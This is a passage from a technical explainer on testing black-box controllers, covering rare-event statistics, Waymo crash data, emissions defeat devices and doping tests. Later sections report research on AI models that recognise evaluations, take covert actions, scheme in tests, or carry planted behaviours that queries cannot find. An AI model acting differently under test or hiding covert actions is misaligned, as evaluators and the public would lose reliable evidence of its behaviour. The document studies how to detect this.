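F is 1 for a run that fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose leaders brake harder than 7 m/s² in one encounter out of 100,000. The tester includes such braking in half of her 1,000 simulated runs, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If 100 of them fail and no others do, the estimate is 100 × 0.00002/1,000, or two failures per million encounters, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain random sampling would need about 50 million runs for the same precision.

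That precision applies only to the failures she has already thought of. Her other 500 runs, with ordinary braking, had no failures, but by the zero-failure bound this shows only that the failure rate in ordinary braking is below about 0.6%. That limit is 3,000 times the estimate, so an unknown fault in ordinary traffic could make the true rate far higher. The estimate is also proportional to the assumed frequency of hard braking, so it should be doubled if leaders brake that hard twice as often as assumed.

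Choosing q is easier when each disturbance can depend on the current state of the simulation. The sampling method in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems* works this way because a sudden slowdown matters more when the gap is already short.

Splitting, another method of rare-event simulation, breaks one improbable event into several fairly probable steps. The tester simulates ordinary traffic 1,000 times and sets a first threshold for the gap, small enough that about 10% of the runs cross it. She saves the state of the simulation at each crossing, starts 1,000 new runs from these states with fresh random traffic, and sets a smaller threshold. If the sixth threshold is a collision and one run in ten crosses the threshold at each stage, the estimated collision rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from 6,000 runs. The standard error is at least about 23% of the estimate,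 and higher if many of the later runs descend from the same few early ones. The saved state must include the controller's memory. Splitting also depends on the gap shrinking gradually, so it would not help find a hidden mode that an exact sequence of inputs triggers.

Since both methods need a simulator, the rate they produce also depends on how closely the simulated plant matches the real one.

### Starting from other evidence

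A tester usually knows something about a controller before she tests it. Bayesian inference lets her combine that evidence with the test results, but she must first assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could defend such a detailed opinion. Conservative Bayesian inference requires her to state only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of probabilities that agrees with that belief.

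Let θ be her initial confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be the larger rate that she wants to rule out. In the least favourable case, the controller either fails at exactly ε or just above p. After n clean runs, her confidence that the rate is at most p is therefore at least:

θ·(1 − ε)^n / [θ·(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)·(1 − p)^n]

With θ = 0.9, ε = one in a million and p = one in 1,000, about 750 clean runs raise this confidence to 95%. Without the earlier evidence she would need 3,000, although that figure is for classical confidence. If she instead wants to confirm the original one-in-a-million belief, p equals ε and the two terms in n cancel. Her guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many clean runs she adds, because a controller just below the limit and one just above it produce practically the same results.

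In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied autonomous vehicles with this kind of problem in mind. The difficulty for any controller is justifying the initial 90%. Littlewood and Strigini considered the developer's track record as one source of evidence for it. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the tester knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes give 86%, assuming each project is equally likely to succeed. A new training run on different data may differ too much from earlier ones for even this figure to apply.

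Safety engineers still use statistical testing despite these limits. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. These tests are often practical for supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 runs.

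### Guarantees from a hundred runs

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the next run from fairly few earlier runs, without a model of the controller. Suppose the tester records the smallest gap in each of 99 runs, and the lowest of these is 6.2 m. If the next run comes from the same conditions, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the lowest value, so the next run has at most a 1% chance of going below 6.2 m.

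The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs she might have collected. In her own set, the lowest gap might be unusually high by luck. To allow for this, she can treat "below 6.2 m" as a failure that has not yet occurred and apply the zero-failure bound, which gives a 95% upper limit of 3%. Anyone who reports "99% coverage" should therefore state whether the figure is the average or a limit for the data actually collected.

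She can use the same method to check a surrogate by recording its largest error in each of 99 held-out runs. She must count whole runs, not rows of the log. The 1% guarantee holds only while the conditions stay the same, so it no longer applies if she checks the surrogate behind calm leaders and then uses it to predict how the controller responds to an aggressive one.

Not every method called verification provides such a guarantee. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for regulators who can observe a robot but not inspect its controller. The regulator writes requirements in signal temporal logic and calculates the robustness of each recorded run. The regulator then gives the designer the total robustness, the worst value and the average among runs that broke the rule. The designer uses these to adjust the training reward and retrains the controller.

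A learned driver in the video game *Super Mario Kart* had to return to the track within 60 time steps whenever it left. It obeyed this rule in 8 of 100 runs before retraining and 99 of 100 afterwards. One failure in 100 independent runs gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 4.7% on the failure rate. The worst violation was as severe after retraining as before. All the runs used the same track and fixed conditions, and differed only because the controller is partly random, so the 4.7% limit applies only to that track.

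Sakano and colleagues report that the share of runs obeying a rule rose by an average of 43.8 percentage points across all six rules tested, on this driver and a small wheeled robot. That average appears to include an error. For the rule against sharp turns, their results show a rise from 9% to 36%, which is 27 points, but the caption gives 53. Using 27, the average is 39.5 points.

Sakano and colleagues state that the method does not address coverage or rare events. It is therefore more useful for finding which rules a controller breaks, and how badly, than for certifying how rarely it breaks them. They also mention a Bayesian method for verifying behaviour over time. That method suits systems with few parameters and assumes partial access to the control functions, so a tester with a true black box could not use it.

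### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes crash rates that show how these calculations work out for a real fleet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with estimates for human drivers on similar streets:

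| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even a count this small supports a strong claim because the difference is so large. The 95% upper limit for a count of three is 7.75, which is still 87% below the human figure. However, Waymo relies on police reports for this category and marks a crash as unknown if it cannot obtain the report in time, so a few late reports could noticeably change the count.

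An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that this figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Given the random variation in a count of 64, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

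The IIHS count also depends on an oracle, in this case the researchers' judgement of which incidents a driver would have reported. They needed to make that judgement because companies must report even minor contact to the federal government, and they kept only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles. Results also differed by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

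The human benchmark matters as much as the count of Waymo's crashes. Waymo raises its injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, and its benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times that for Phoenix. These choices affect the size of Waymo's advantage, but they would have to be badly wrong to remove it.

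It is harder to tell how much of the advantage belongs to the learned controller. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that comparing cars full of modern sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. The mileage also covers successive versions of the software rather than one fixed controller. An average can hide large differences between situations. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the same article that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

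The mileage is still too low to support a claim about deaths. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and their death rate covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison excludes motorways. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. But the fleet added 50 million miles in the three months to June, more than twice what Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would cover in a year. At that pace, it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027.

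## When the controller behaves differently outside the test

Suppose a tester has logged the controller's action after each of a million histories, where a history is everything the controller has received since its last reset. A second controller that takes the same action after each of those histories, but brakes fully after any other history, would have produced the same log. The tester therefore cannot tell from the log which of the two she tested, however she analyses it. Controllers that cannot be distinguished using the available data are called observationally equivalent.

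To choose between them, she has to assume something that is not in the log, such as the shape of the response between logged points or a limit on the number of states. Such assumptions are often reasonable, since neither a manufacturer nor a training algorithm is likely to produce a car that brakes fully after exactly the histories she did not log. It is much less safe to assume that test runs resemble ordinary use if the controller receives any input that differs between the two.

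*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple proof that an average score can hide a difference between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. In its example, one AI model shows some behaviour every time in test-like conditions and never in ordinary use, while another shows it half the time in both. If an evaluator draws half of her runs from each condition and reports only the average, both models score 50%. To distinguish the models, she has to report the two conditions separately, which she can't do if all her runs are tests.

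### Different objectives, same behaviour

Observational equivalence also affects attempts to infer a controller's objective. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that the recorded behaviour would maximise. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero in every situation always fits, because every behaviour then earns the same. Researchers can exclude that answer by hand, but less obvious ambiguities remain.

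Take the cruise control on an empty road again, where y is the excess speed and u is the adjustment to the engine's drive, and suppose that dy/dt = u. Here are two possible objectives, each a cost that the controller should minimise over the whole run:

A: ∫ (y² + 4·u²) dt

B: ∫ (y² + 4·u² + 3·y·u) dt

Both objectives penalise speed errors and large adjustments. Objective B also penalises adding drive when the car is too fast and rewards reducing it. But since u = dy/dt, the extra term totals 1.5 × (final y² − initial y²). The final error is zero for any controller that eventually reaches the set speed, and no controller can change the initial error, so the extra term is the same for all of them. Both objectives therefore have the same best controller, u = −0.5·y, and nobody can tell from logs of that controller on this plant which objective its developers used.

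This ambiguity is harmless if a tester only wants to predict what a frozen controller will do on the same plant, but it matters if she uses the inferred objective to predict a retrained version. On a vehicle with strong drag, where dy/dt = u − 0.5·y, the best controller is u = −0.21·y under objective A and u = −0.44·y under objective B, so the controller for B corrects a speed error about twice as strongly. Ng, Harada and Russell described a general family of reward changes like this one in 1999, as a way to speed up training without altering the best behaviour.

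A controller can also learn an objective other than the one its developers rewarded if the two coincide during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently, so the failure was not a general loss of skill. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, and researchers at DeepMind published further examples later that year. In 2025 Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported that the problem was less common when training concentrated on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, though such training did not always prevent it.

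Someone who tested the CoinRun agent only on new levels with the coin on the right would have found nothing wrong, however many levels she tried. Moving the coin would expose the problem, and that test is obvious once she thinks of it. To design a similar test for a driving controller, she would first have to notice which features always occurred together in training, which usually requires information about the training data.

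### Cars that recognised the emissions test

A manufacturer may also deliberately make software behave differently under test. Until a few years ago, a new car model in the European Union had to pass an emissions test on a rolling road, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver followed a fixed 20-minute speed profile, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), while instruments measured the exhaust. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) argue that using a single, precisely defined test made it trivial to program a car to recognise the test and switch off the exhaust cleaning at other times. Manufacturers sold millions of diesel cars with such software over more than ten years.

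In a 2014 study, researchers at West Virginia University fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had met it on a rolling road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from inputs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running.

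Contag, Li and colleagues later examined the engine software itself in *How They Did It* (2017). They found that Volkswagen's code compared the distance the car had covered at each moment with the profiles of known test cycles.

Engineers wrote that check by hand, but a training algorithm could produce a similar one without anyone intending it. Suppose developers trained an engine controller for low emissions on recordings of official tests, and for power and fuel economy on recordings of road trips. The controller would score well if it used any input that distinguished the two sets. Steering angle would work, because the steering wheel hardly moves on a rolling road.

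### How a doping test works

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a black-box test for this kind of software. They call software doped if its maker has deliberately given it behaviour that goes against the interests of its users or of society. The idea behind the test is that a car that is clean on the official cycle should also be reasonably clean on a slightly different one. A contract defines "slightly" and "reasonably":

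| Part of the contract | Value in their experiment |
|---|---|
| Standard input | The speed profile of the official cycle, 1,180 seconds long |
| Standard output | The car's average NOx emissions per kilometre on that cycle |
| Input tolerance, κi | 15 km/h at every second |
| Output tolerance, κo | 180 mg/km |

Let v(t) be the speed on an altered cycle and N the resulting NOx per kilometre, and let v₀(t) and N₀ be the corresponding values for the standard cycle. The pass rule is:

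if |v(t) − v₀(t)| ≤ κi at every second t, then |N − N₀| ≤ κo

The contract does not cover a drive that strays more than 15 km/h from the standard cycle, so such a drive cannot fail, whatever the car emits afterwards. If the car's output is partly random, the rule compares the sets of outputs possible on the standard and altered cycles. Every output in either set must be within 180 mg/km of some output in the other.

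The researchers tested a Nissan van with a 1.5-litre Renault diesel engine on a rolling road. They drove the standard cycle once and then two altered versions. In one, they raised the acceleration from 0.94 to 1.5 m/s² at four points. In the other, they added a small sine wave to the speed, 5·sin(0.5·t) km/h, so the van sped up and slowed down about every 13 seconds.

| Drive | CO2 (g/km) | NOx (mg/km) | Difference in NOx | Result |
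|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cycle | 189 | 180 | – | reference |
| Harder acceleration | 186 | 204 | +24 | pass |
| Sine wave | 182 | 584 | +404 | fail |

Both altered drives stayed within 15 km/h of the standard drive, so the contract applied to both. With the sine wave, the van emitted 3.2 times as much NOx as on the standard cycle, an increase of more than twice the tolerance. The engine was probably not working harder overall. Although the sine wave adds accelerations of up to 0.7 m/s², CO2 emissions, which closely follow fuel consumption, were slightly lower than on the standard cycle.

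### Why a fail convicts and a pass does not clear

A failed drive proves that the car broke the contract, provided the measurements are right. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the software or the car's behaviour on other cycles, and no number of clean drives afterwards can cancel the result. One possible objection is that the van's emissions might vary a lot from run to run. The researchers report only one drive of each type, so they cannot rule this out entirely. But for 584 mg/km to fall within the tolerance, the van would sometimes have to emit at least 404 mg/km on the standard cycle, more than twice what they measured. Repeating the standard cycle a few times would be an easy way to check.

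However, the van violated a contract that the researchers wrote themselves. The result does not prove that anyone programmed the software to recognise the official test. The engineers might only have tuned the exhaust cleaning too narrowly around the speeds and accelerations of the official cycle. The standard result also differed from the van's data sheet. Biewer and colleagues attribute this difference to a lack of calibration and of the manufacturer's usual preparations. The contract uses the measured value as its reference, so a lower value would have made the sine-wave result look worse.

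The same experiment shows why a pass means much less. A tester who stopped after the drive with harder acceleration would have reported a pass, but the van failed the next drive by a wide margin. The input tolerance allows far more cycles than anyone could drive.

Many more drives of this type would still miss some kinds of defeat software. All three drives took place on the rolling road, so a car that recognised a test by the motionless steering wheel would have kept its exhaust cleaning on throughout. A check of distance against time, like the one in Volkswagen's code, might also have recognised the sine-wave drive as a test, because that drive covered only 1.3% more distance than the standard one. Biewer and colleagues state that their algorithm can also detect the types of defeat software found at Volkswagen and Audi, but this requires different altered cycles.

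Random behaviour in a car creates a further difficulty that more driving cannot remove. Part of the rule requires every output possible on the standard cycle to have a close match among those possible on the altered cycle. To check this, a tester would need to know all the possible outputs, but each drive shows her only one, and a match she has not yet seen may just be rare.

The test therefore depends heavily on which altered cycles she picks. To find good candidates without hundreds of drives, Biewer, Baum and colleagues predicted emissions from logs of ordinary road trips. For any speed and acceleration, their model takes the average NOx from all logged seconds with similar values. A search program then looked for cycles within 15 km/h of the official one that would break the contract:

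| Car | Predicted NOx, standard cycle | Output tolerance | Highest predicted NOx found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi A6, 2020 | 86 mg/km | 88 mg/km | 182 mg/km, a fail |
| Audi A6, 2021 | 9 mg/km | 40 mg/km | 11 mg/km, a pass |

The researchers left driving these cycles with the real cars to future work, so the fail is so far only a prediction. Their method could also miss a car that cleans its exhaust only in the laboratory. The model predicts emissions for both the standard and the altered cycle from road data, so both predictions would be high and the difference between them could be small. A tester can catch such a car by comparing the prediction for the standard cycle with a laboratory measurement.

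European regulators have since replaced the old cycle with a more realistic one and added a test on public roads. The road test makes it much harder for a controller to detect that it is being tested by checking for a rolling road or a fixed speed profile.

### AI models that recognise evaluations

Evaluators of language models have a similar problem, because a model may be able to detect a test from the text it receives. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training also made the models more likely to reason that they were in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and rarer when they inserted it.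 Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

The strength of the effect varies between models. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a later experiment with open-weight reasoning models found that inserting or removing such statements had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

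Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can recognise a test when asked directly. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a real user. They calculated how often a randomly chosen evaluation got a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

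These figures measure whether models can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer, and they had to assume that the models answered honestly. The scores for real conversations also depended on which model had written the replies. In a comparison of six models, this accounted for 11% of the variation in those scores. This complicates a popular way of making tests realistic, in which an evaluator takes a real conversation and has the model under test rewrite the last replies. Li and colleagues could still detect the original model's influence after up to nine messages had been rewritten.

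A model that never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals that separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations in all six open-weight models they examined. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which replies contained one. The signals may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary conversations.

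### Making the test harder to recognise

If a controller might respond to a feature of one particular test, the tester can vary the test. She should choose the variations at random after the vendor has handed over the software, so that nobody can prepare for them. If the controller behaves badly in 20% of the possible variations, 14 chosen at random have a 96% chance of including at least one bad one (1 − 0.8¹⁴). Varying the test doesn't help if the controller responds to a feature that all the variations share, such as the rolling road, the test track's location or the perfectly clean sensor readings of a simulator.

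Comparing test results with data from ordinary use can reveal the effect of a shared feature even if she doesn't know what it is. Suppose she has logs of 100 occasions on which the leader braked in ordinary traffic. She reproduces each on a test track with the same speeds, starting gap and braking, and for each pair subtracts the smallest gap on the road from the smallest gap on the track. If the differences average 1.5 m and their standard deviation is 4 m, the standard error is 4/√100 = 0.4 m, so the controller almost certainly keeps a larger gap on the track.

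The controller may behave differently on the road because the surface is wetter or the car more heavily loaded, rather than because it recognises the test track. To find the cause, the tester can remove the differences one at a time, or add a suspected cue to an ordinary drive. Test equipment can also be a cue, so she might fit the instruments to a customer's car and check whether its behaviour changes from one week to the next. If one of eight known differences is responsible on its own, she can find it by bisection in three comparisons.

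She also needs to apply the same oracle in both settings, as Vishwarupe and colleagues stress, or a change in scoring will look like a change in behaviour. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If scheming is 20 percentage points more common in use than in the test, the true rate in use is 25% and the claim is false. The weaker claim that the model can scheme is still true, because it schemed in some test runs. Some tests have no counterpart in ordinary use, so nobody can estimate the difference for them.

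The tester can also run unannounced tests, borrowing cars from ordinary owners instead of accepting one from the manufacturer. If the controller runs on the vendor's server, she can use an ordinary customer account and mix her probes with normal requests, where the terms of service allow it. This hides who is testing, but the content of an unusual probe may still give it away. Biewer, Baum and colleagues mention a practical obstacle, which is that car-rental companies usually prohibit tests on a rolling road.

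None of these methods can guarantee that she will find a deliberately hidden behaviour. If an exact sequence of inputs triggers it, finding that sequence by trial can take thousands of years. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some planted behaviours cannot be found with any feasible number of queries.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

These limits have led to a debate about how much access auditors should have to AI systems. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access, each of which could help to detect a dependence on test conditions in a different way:

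| Access | What the auditor gets | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of her choice | Comparing responses with and without a suspected cue |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output | Noticing a cue's influence before it is strong enough to change the output |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain the system | Searching for the input changes that affect the output most, and altering internal signals |
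| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Finding out whether the training data contained the test |

Casper and colleagues object that black-box auditors can test only a tiny share of possible inputs and cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. They add that a developer who knows what the auditors will test can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault, much as the diesel manufacturers did.

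Companies object that wider access would endanger trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. They conclude that auditors should get more access when more is at stake and should always state what access they had.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on the advantages of black-box access. It protects proprietary technology and costs less than the alternatives. The same audit works for systems with quite different designs, and auditors can use it before release and on situations that have not yet occurred. They also argue that what an auditor observes this way is definitely the system's own behaviour, whereas evidence from code or training data is less conclusive. They recommend black-box access as a minimum but accept that it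 is not always sufficient, because it cannot reveal, for example, a developer's intentions.

The two papers disagree less than their recommendations might suggest, since both support giving auditors more than black-box access in some cases. Test recognition most weakens the argument that black-box evidence is more conclusive. The van really did emit 180 mg/km on the standard cycle, but that figure was a poor guide to its emissions on a slightly different cycle.

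More access helps only if auditors can interpret what they see. Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of engine software and found known defeat devices in 406 of them. Finding these through test drives would have taken an enormous number of drives. But they were looking for code that engineers had written, and a neural network that uses the steering angle as a cue contains no such code. Methods for finding the equivalent in a network are less mature, though there has been some progress. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then made it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity, which auditors with only black-box access could not have done.

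How much access an auditor needs also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which one hypothesis stands until the evidence against it is strong enough, like a presumption in law. If the law presumes that a car is clean, one failed doping test can overturn the presumption, so an auditor may need only the car and a rolling road. If the manufacturer has to prove that the car is clean, passing such tests is not enough, and it would have to offer other evidence, such as road measurements or the code.

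## Testing a controller that is still learning

A fitted model or a clean test record describes the controller as it was during testing. If the controller goes on learning, the description can be out of date within hours. Suppose a tester probes a car-following controller in the morning with both cars travelling at 20 m/s and a gap of 35 m, and the controller brakes at 1 m/s². In the evening, after a hundred other runs, she repeats the probe and the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s². She has to find out how the controller changed before she can tell how far to rely on her log.

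### Memory, learning and new releases

| What changes | How it shows in the log |
|---|---|
| Memory, within a run | The response shifts during the run and returns to its old value after a reset |
| Parameters, through experience | The response shifts, usually gradually, and stays shifted after a reset. Copies with different experience drift apart |
| The software, through a release from the maker | The response jumps on a particular date in every copy that received the release, whatever each copy had experienced |

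In-context learning in large language models is one form of adaptation within a run. The model picks up a task or pattern from the text it has received so far while its weights stay the same, and the effect disappears when a new conversation starts.

In the example, the tester first resets the car. If it brakes at 1 m/s² again, the cause was memory. If it still accelerates, she repeats the probe on a second, untested car of the same model. If the second car brakes, the first one probably learned from her tests. If both accelerate, the maker has probably changed the software. The last two causes can overlap, because a maker may collect data from every car, retrain the controller and send the result to the whole fleet.

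The measuring equipment can change as well. *MOSS* (2026) uses a language model as the oracle to monitor search and recommendation systems, and warns that the provider may replace that model without notice. A tester can check for this by having the oracle rejudge stored responses and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones.

Unannounced changes are fairly common when a system runs on the vendor's server. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly probes of 189 language-model services from 10 providers over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected models with freely available weights, which users might have expected to stay the same. Two providers declined to give details when the researchers asked.

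### Probes as training data

A learning controller cannot tell a probe from ordinary experience unless somebody arranges for it to. Take a cruise control that adapts to its driver. Each time the driver switches it on, it moves its time gap h by 1% of the way towards the time gap at that moment. It starts at h = 1.5 s, with a standstill gap of 10 m. A tester who is studying short gaps switches it on 100 times at 20 m/s, 20 m behind the leader, where the time gap is (20 − 10)/20 = 0.5 s. Afterwards:

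h = 0.5 + (1.5 − 0.5) × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.87 s

The target gap at 20 m/s has shrunk from 40 m to 27 m, which is why the car in the opening example accelerated at a gap of 35 m. Although all her probes were legitimate, they have made the car more dangerous for its next driver.

An illegitimate input can have a much larger effect. If the radar reports a gap of 1,000 m at switch-on, the apparent time gap is 49.5 s, and this single reading moves h by 0.48 s, as far as about 65 of the short-gap runs do. A limit on the size of each update would help, but an outside tester cannot see whether there is one.

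A controller can learn a good deal from test data. *Learning from the Test* (2026) trains a new controller on the runs that fuzzers such as MDPFuzz produce while looking for failures, then compares it with the original. In the experiments, these data were valuable for training competent controllers. The researchers trained the new controller deliberately and offline, so the result does not show how much a controller in service would learn from the same runs.

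A tester who varies the leader's speed to make her log informative also gives the controller the variation it needs to learn. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains that adaptive controllers need this variation, called excitation. Once the controller has reduced its error to almost zero, it has little left to correct, so learning stops or starts to follow measurement noise.

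### Freezing, copying and shuffling

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the controller | Every method for frozen controllers applies | The vendor has to help, and the results do not cover what the controller learns later |
| Save a snapshot and restore it before each probe | Every probe meets the same version | Access to the complete state, and time for each restore |
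| Test a copy | The controller in service learns nothing from the probes | The original goes on learning, so the copy falls behind |
| Shuffle the order of the probes | Drift does not look like the effect of a particular probe | More scatter, and an average over changing versions |
| Repeat a fixed set of reference probes | The size and rough date of any drift | Test time, and the reference probes are experience too |
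| Keep an unprobed copy | The effect of the probes can be separated from other changes | A second machine with similar everyday use |

A snapshot is usually the best choice if the vendor will provide one. The tester can also use it to study the learning itself, by making several copies, giving each a different experience, freezing them and running the same probes on all of them. Experience then becomes another input. For the cruise control, one copy might get 100 short-gap starts, another 100 ordinary starts and a third a single false reading. She can't try every possible experience, though, and there are far more combinations than for single runs.

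Shuffling the probes is easy but less effective. Suppose a response drifts steadily by 0.5 m/s² over a session. If she runs all her dry-road probes first and then all her wet-road probes, the drift alone creates a difference of 0.25 m/s² between the two averages. If she runs them in random order, the drift creates no difference on average, but it adds scatter to the individual responses with a standard deviation of 0.5/√12 = 0.14 m/s².

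The unprobed copy works like the control group in a medical trial. Two cars start with the same software, and only one receives the probes. At the end, the tester runs the reference probes on both. If the probed car's acceleration has changed by 0.6 m/s² and the other's by 0.2 m/s², the probes probably account for the 0.4 m/s² difference. With one car in each group, that difference could also come from differences in everyday driving, so she should use several of each if she can.

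### Repeating reference probes

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats drift detection as a statistical test of whether the parameters have changed. A good test raises few false alarms, misses few real changes and needs few queries. If the probe results have a scatter of 0.2 m/s², the difference between the means of 20 reference probes at the start and 20 at the end has a standard error of 0.06 m/s². A change of 0.2 m/s², which corresponds to a change of only 0.05 s in h in the 35 m probe, would then be easy to detect.

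Frequent checks need a stricter threshold for raising an alarm. A tester who checks daily for 100 days and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time should expect about five false alarms. Hourly monitoring of 189 services for four months involves roughly half a million comparisons, so even a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 50 false alarms, more than the 37 changes that *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports. The paper's method compares each block of 24 responses with the previous 24 and tracks how much that comparison normally varies.

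Comparing each day's results only with the previous day's can miss slow drift. If h grows by 0.005 s a day, the reference response changes by only 0.02 m/s² from one day to the next, but after 100 days the car follows 10 m further back at 20 m/s. The tester should therefore also compare each new result with those from the first day.

The reference set should contain situations in which a change would matter, including a few hard ones. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni et al., 2025) runs several different controllers on a large pool of candidate situations and selects those that are solvable, varied and difficult, so that the set reveals typical flaws instead of those of a single controller. Such a set should stay useful after an update. The tester should hold some of the situations in reserve, because a controller that learns from the reference probes may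 improve only on those probes.

If the vendor will not freeze or copy the controller and the tester has only one, she can still keep the test period short, record the date and reported version with every response, and leave the illegitimate inputs until last. She can also split the log into early and late halves and test whether they differ, as *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) does with repeated questions to language models. If they do, the late half better represents the present controller.

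Such a log supports a weaker claim. Suppose she makes 3,000 clean runs in a month while the controller changes every week. The zero-failure bound on the average failure rate over the four versions is 0.1%. Only about 750 of the runs belong to the current version, so the bound for that version is 0.4%, and next week's version has no runs yet. She should report the dates of the runs with the result.

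### How much old evidence survives an update

If the new version fails on a run, there are two possibilities. Either it behaves as the old version would have, in which case the old version fails too, or the two versions behave differently. Therefore:

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the versions differ)

Suppose earlier tests showed that the old version fails in at most 0.1% of runs, and the updated version behaves differently in 2% of runs. The limit on the new version's failure rate is then 2.1%, about twenty times as high. To show that the versions differ in fewer than 0.1% of runs, the tester needs about 3,000 comparisons with no differences, and the limit for the new version is still 0.2%. A small update can therefore require as much testing as the original campaign. If each of the two limits has 95% confidence, their sum is only guaranteed to have 90%. For 95% overall,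 each campaign needs about 3,700 runs.

The calculation assumes that every difference is a failure, so she can lower the limit by examining the differences. If she judges 150 randomly chosen differing runs and the new version fails in none, its failure rate among differing runs is at most 2%. Differing runs then add 2% × 2% = 0.04% to the limit, for a total of 0.14%. At a disagreement rate of 2%, collecting 150 differing runs takes about 7,500 comparisons.

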